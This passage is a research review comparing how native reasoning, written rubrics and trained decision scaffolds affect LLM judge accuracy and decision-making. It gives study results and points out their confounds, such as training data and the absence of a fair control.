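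On safety, written criteria worked better than native reasoning in the two larger models. With reasoning off, a rubric that described a correct refusal and common mistakes raised their accuracy to 84.5% and 95.3%, and it needed less computation than native reasoning. But the rubric lowered the smallest model's accuracy to 44.0%. A rubric gives the judge information about what counts as a good answer, while the box scaffold gives no such information about objects.

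Native reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to presentation. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, its verdict stayed the same in 91.3% of cases with reasoning and 83.4% without. When they made the worse answer longer, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Jayarao and colleagues did not compare native reasoning with a CoT prompt, so the study does not show whether prompted steps would have had the same effect.

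### Training on questions, options and criteria

In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (November 2026), Jansen also proposed training models to use a scaffold as their native form of reasoning. The model states the question, lists the options and criteria, and picks the option with the highest weighted total, as in DecisionFlow. Jansen trained five Qwen3.5 models on examples written by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

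The evaluation used 100 synthetic questions. Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model of the same size.

| Parameters | Questions with all calculations correct | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2% | 98% |
| 2 billion | 15% | 87% |
| 4 billion | 65% | 82% |
| 9 billion | 87% | 79% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 61% |

This is weak evidence of better decisions. The questions have no known correct answers, so the test measures only which answer one judge model chose. The two columns also move in opposite directions. The smallest model calculated correctly on only 2 of 100 questions, yet the judge chose its answers 98 times. Weighing the options correctly cannot explain that result, but a change in style or detail might. Correct arithmetic would not prove that a decision is good either, because a model can calculate correctly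 with badly chosen weights.

The smaller models also learned from text written by a much larger one, which could improve their answers whatever form the reasoning took. Jansen did not include a fair control, which would train the same models on ordinary reasoning by the same 27-billion-parameter model about the same questions. The paper supports the narrower conclusion that larger models can learn to carry out this procedure reliably.

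### Tokens, training data and recall

None of these studies compares trained reasoning with a scaffold of the same length. GLM-5.3 wrote more than twice as much at the setting where it scored higher, so some of its gain may come from extra computation of any kind. Extra computation is harder to credit for the household-object models' gains, since they became more accurate while taking fewer turns. Their training data is the more likely confound. The AutoThink results have a similar confound, since a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one kind of generated case rose from 61.5% to 75.8% when the StartLux team added related tasks to its training.

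Some questions depend more on what a model remembers than on how it compares the options. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 25 model configurations on 10,938 questions from many fields in *General Decision Models*. Native reasoning added about six to nine points to the overall accuracy of three open-weight models, but almost nothing on questions about long documents, where the evidence is in the prompt. In medicine, finance and law, GPT-6-Luna ranked first or second with its reasoning set to none. A model may not need to compare four diagnoses in writing if it knows the relevant medical fact, and it can still choose wrongly after a careful comparison if it doesn't.

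Direct answers can also depend on the evidence. The StartLux team removed a supporting sentence or paragraph from questions and measured the answer probabilities before any reasoning. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90% to 97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. Irrelevant changes shifted it by less than 0.015.

Duan and colleagues trained a model to immediately make the choice it would have reached by reasoning. They had Qwen3.8-27B reason twice about each of 39,279 questions and averaged its final probabilities for each option. They then trained the same model to produce those averages without reasoning first. After training, the model scored 79.2% without reasoning. The original model had scored 73.8% without reasoning and 79.5% with it.

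The direct answers recovered most of the benefit of reasoning in tasks such as recognising a user's intention or an emotion, but a quarter or less on the exam questions in GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to weigh options in a single pass but still needs written steps for intermediate calculations. They built both the benchmark and the model, so this result also needs an outside test. If it holds, a model could learn to choose the key from three short descriptions without writing out its reasoning about the options.
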